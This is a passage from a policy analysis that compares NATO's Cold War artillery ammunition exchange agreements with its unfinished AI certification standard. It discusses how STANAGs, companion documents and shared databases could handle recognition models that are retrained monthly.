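Allies did better with shells in the late 1970s, when American engineers negotiated agreements on exchanging ammunition with Germany, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium and France. NATO already had catalogues of ammunition that one member could fire from another's guns in a wartime emergency, but it did not allow this in training. *Safety and Interoperability Agreements on Bilateral Use of Artillery, Tank, and Mortar* (Pryor, 1979) reports that the Americans had not test-fired most of the listed combinations of guns and ammunition or analysed them in detail.

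The US Army's command in Europe proposed the exchange in November 1977 so that troops would get used to one another's ammunition. The engineers signed an agreement with Germany on the largest howitzer four months later, during a three-day visit. By May 1979 they had considered 48 pairings of a weapon system with a partner country.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agreement signed | 20 |
| Dropped because the two countries did not both use the system | 19 |
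| Unsafe to exchange in training | 5 |
| Unsuitable for training | 4 |

The talks revealed problems that the STANAGs had not anticipated. Britain had modified its 175 mm shell and its loading mechanism, so the two countries could no longer exchange that ammunition. Many allies lacked the latest changes to the American technical files. Belgium's stock reports listed one version of a mortar shell, but the data cards showed that Belgium held an older one. The Americans refused to fire the older version because its charge might detonate and burst the barrel. A model file could also have the wrong version name, which is a good reason to check fingerprints instead of names.

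Even the engineers' review missed a problem with the primer, the part that ignites the charge. Germany used a different one, and both sides expected the difference not to matter. When American troops fired the German primers, two failed to go off and many others needed several pulls of the lanyard. Nobody would have learned this from the agreement. Allies who accept each other's test results should likewise expect some problems to appear only when one country's software runs on another's equipment.

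These agreements succeeded where the later firing tables failed, probably because they were narrower and met an immediate need. Each one named particular components, and the partners exchanged full technical files for them. They also promised to keep sharing malfunction reports, investigation results and any design changes that might affect compatibility. Troops were about to fire the shells in training, so errors would soon be discovered. After the Cold War, allies had less money and less reason to fire one another's ammunition, and a table could be missing for years before anyone noticed.

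Each agreement covered only the United States and one other country, so Germany and Belgium still had to make their own arrangements. Other NATO members did begin to reach agreements among themselves after the Americans presented theirs to NATO's standardization agency in November 1978. A similar set of agreements might be quicker than a STANAG for a recognition model that only a few countries use, but it would become unwieldy if most of the alliance used the model.

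### NATO's AI certification standard

NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021, sets out six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, NATO and its members must give each AI application a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life cycle, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures".

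The phrase "life cycle" should cover a model after retraining as well as before. However, the principle relies on established procedures, which assume a fixed configuration, and retraining changes that configuration. The words "and/or" also leave open who certifies. Britain and Estonia could each follow their own national procedure, reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both comply with the principle.

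A year later ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members nominated by each ally, to put the principles into practice. The board first met on 7 February 2023 and began work on an AI certification standard, which NATO (2023) said it would finish by the end of that year. The standard was to include quality controls and turn the principles, especially governability, traceability and reliability, into "concrete checks and balances".

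Even if the board's standard had arrived on time, it would not have given Estonia a certificate to rely on. The board's terms of reference, published by NATO, describe a "process standard", which would presumably govern how an organisation develops and manages AI, not how many tanks a model may miss. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it "once issued", but member countries could choose whether to use it. Until it is issued, the people in charge of NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles.

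NATO does not appear to have published the standard, nearly three years after it was due, though it may have an internal version. Mimi Nguyen, who advised NATO on data and AI, described the board's aims in slides from May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). One aim was to turn the principles into standards and toolkits, but the slides named no finished standard. Nguyen also listed among the main challenges that the technology was developing faster than rules and standards. The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, includes the start of work on the standard but not its completion.

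It is also unclear whether the standard would deal with retraining AI systems, because NATO's public descriptions of it don't mention the subject. When NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, it released only a summary at first, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported. NATO's summary calls for more standards and assessment templates, and for a baseline recommendation on how to test and certify AI. It mentions retraining only for military and civilian staff whose jobs AI might change.

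Slow ratification can't explain this delay because, on the public record, the certification standard never reached ratification by members. It may not have needed to, since it would bind only NATO's own bodies. The board may have found it hard to write checks that fit everything from image analysis to cyber defence, two areas where NATO was trying out AI in 2023. It also had instructions not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

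Meanwhile, NATO has put more emphasis on testing products. Under a plan that its leaders endorsed in June 2025, allies aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months, helped by "NATO standards of approval". In March 2026, a NATO test range in Latvia began its first campaign to test, evaluate, verify and validate uncrewed systems. Six countries, including Estonia, have signed a letter of intent to set up a network of such ranges. NATO has not described what a standard of approval would contain, or whether an approved drone would keep its approval after a software update. The 24-month limit is short for military procurement, but about 24 times as long as the Pentagon's thirty-day target for commercial models.

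### Whether STANAGs are too slow for AI

The argument against using STANAGs for AI is that ratification takes years and models change in weeks, so any standard would be out of date before it came into force. It is hard to say how many years without published figures for ratification, but even if it took only one, a model updated monthly would have changed twelve times by then.

STANAG 4609, NATO's standard for digital video, shows how an agreement that names a version can fall behind, which is a good argument against putting an AI model version in a STANAG. The standard helps allies view one another's drone footage. The edition in force in August 2026 dates from 2020 and adopts an American specification from 2019, though the Americans have since issued newer ones. A video format from 2019 is still usable, but a recognition model from 2019 would be of little help in identifying the tanks of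 2026.

A standard can, however, leave the model unnamed and specify how to report test results, how much notice to give before an update and which records to keep. These requirements can stay the same while the model changes. NATO already has an agreement of this kind for equipment in general, STANAG 4427, which covers configuration management (tracking exactly what a system consists of and how it has changed). An annex on model weights, prompts and thresholds might be easier to agree than a new standard.

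NATO can also change part of a standard without another ratification if the change doesn't significantly affect how people use the standard. The committee approves the change and issues a new version. A larger change produces a new edition, which members have to ratify again. The 2004 agreement on NATO's experimental naval tactics has never needed a new edition, but the document it covers reached its 24th version in December 2025. If the first version came out with the agreement, the navies have updated the document about once every 11 months.

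National details can go in a separate document. NATO's current agreement on refuelling and resupplying ships at sea dates from May 2016. A companion document holds each country's own information, and NATO updated it four times between December 2016 and January 2022 while the agreement stayed the same. An agreement on shared drone labels could divide its contents in a similar way:

| Content | How often it might change | Where it could go |
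|---|---|---|
| The duty to attach a fingerprint and give notice of updates | Every five to ten years | The standard, which members ratify |
| The layout of a test report, with separate counts for forest and open ground | Every year or two | A new version of the standard, if the committee considers the change minor |
| Each country's vehicle categories, thresholds and contact points | About once a year | A companion document |
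| Fingerprints and test results for each model | Monthly | A shared database outside the standard |

Only the first row would always need ratification. A change to the layout of a test report might or might not need it. Adding a column for snow would probably count as minor, but requiring every country to film 500 tanks in forest would not, because it would cost money. If the committee treated too many changes as major, the standard would still fall behind.

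NATO's interoperability profiles are a useful comparison. Each profile lists the technical standards, often with their versions, that systems should use to work together. NATO revises its main collection of profiles, ADatP-34, roughly once a year. Under a related programme, Federated Mission Networking, allies and partners agree on how to connect their networks for a joint operation and issue new specifications about every two years. Countries can test their systems against these specifications at CWIX, a yearly exercise.

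These profiles are faster than most STANAGs, and allies could use them to keep message formats and test reports current, but they are far too slow to list models that change every month. This supports the division in the table, which puts individual models in a database that is updated as often as the models change.

The reply to the critics leaves some of the problem unsolved. A common test report would show Estonia how often July's model misses tanks in forest, but Estonia would still have to decide how many misses to accept. NATO's closest precedent is a pair of vehicle agreements it issued in 1991. One was on common test methods, and the other, STANAG 4358, was on accepting the results of other allies' government tests. A similar pair for recognition models could save a lot of repeated work, though allies would have to revise the test methods much more often than they do for vehicles.

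Members could also weaken such an agreement with reservations. If Britain ratified it but reserved the right to update its models without notice during operations, Estonia would get no warning when it most needed one. Somebody would also have to maintain the database in peacetime, when few people would be using it. Allies let their firing tables lapse for decades, and many of the old shells still flew as they always had, but a list of approved models would be wrong within a month.
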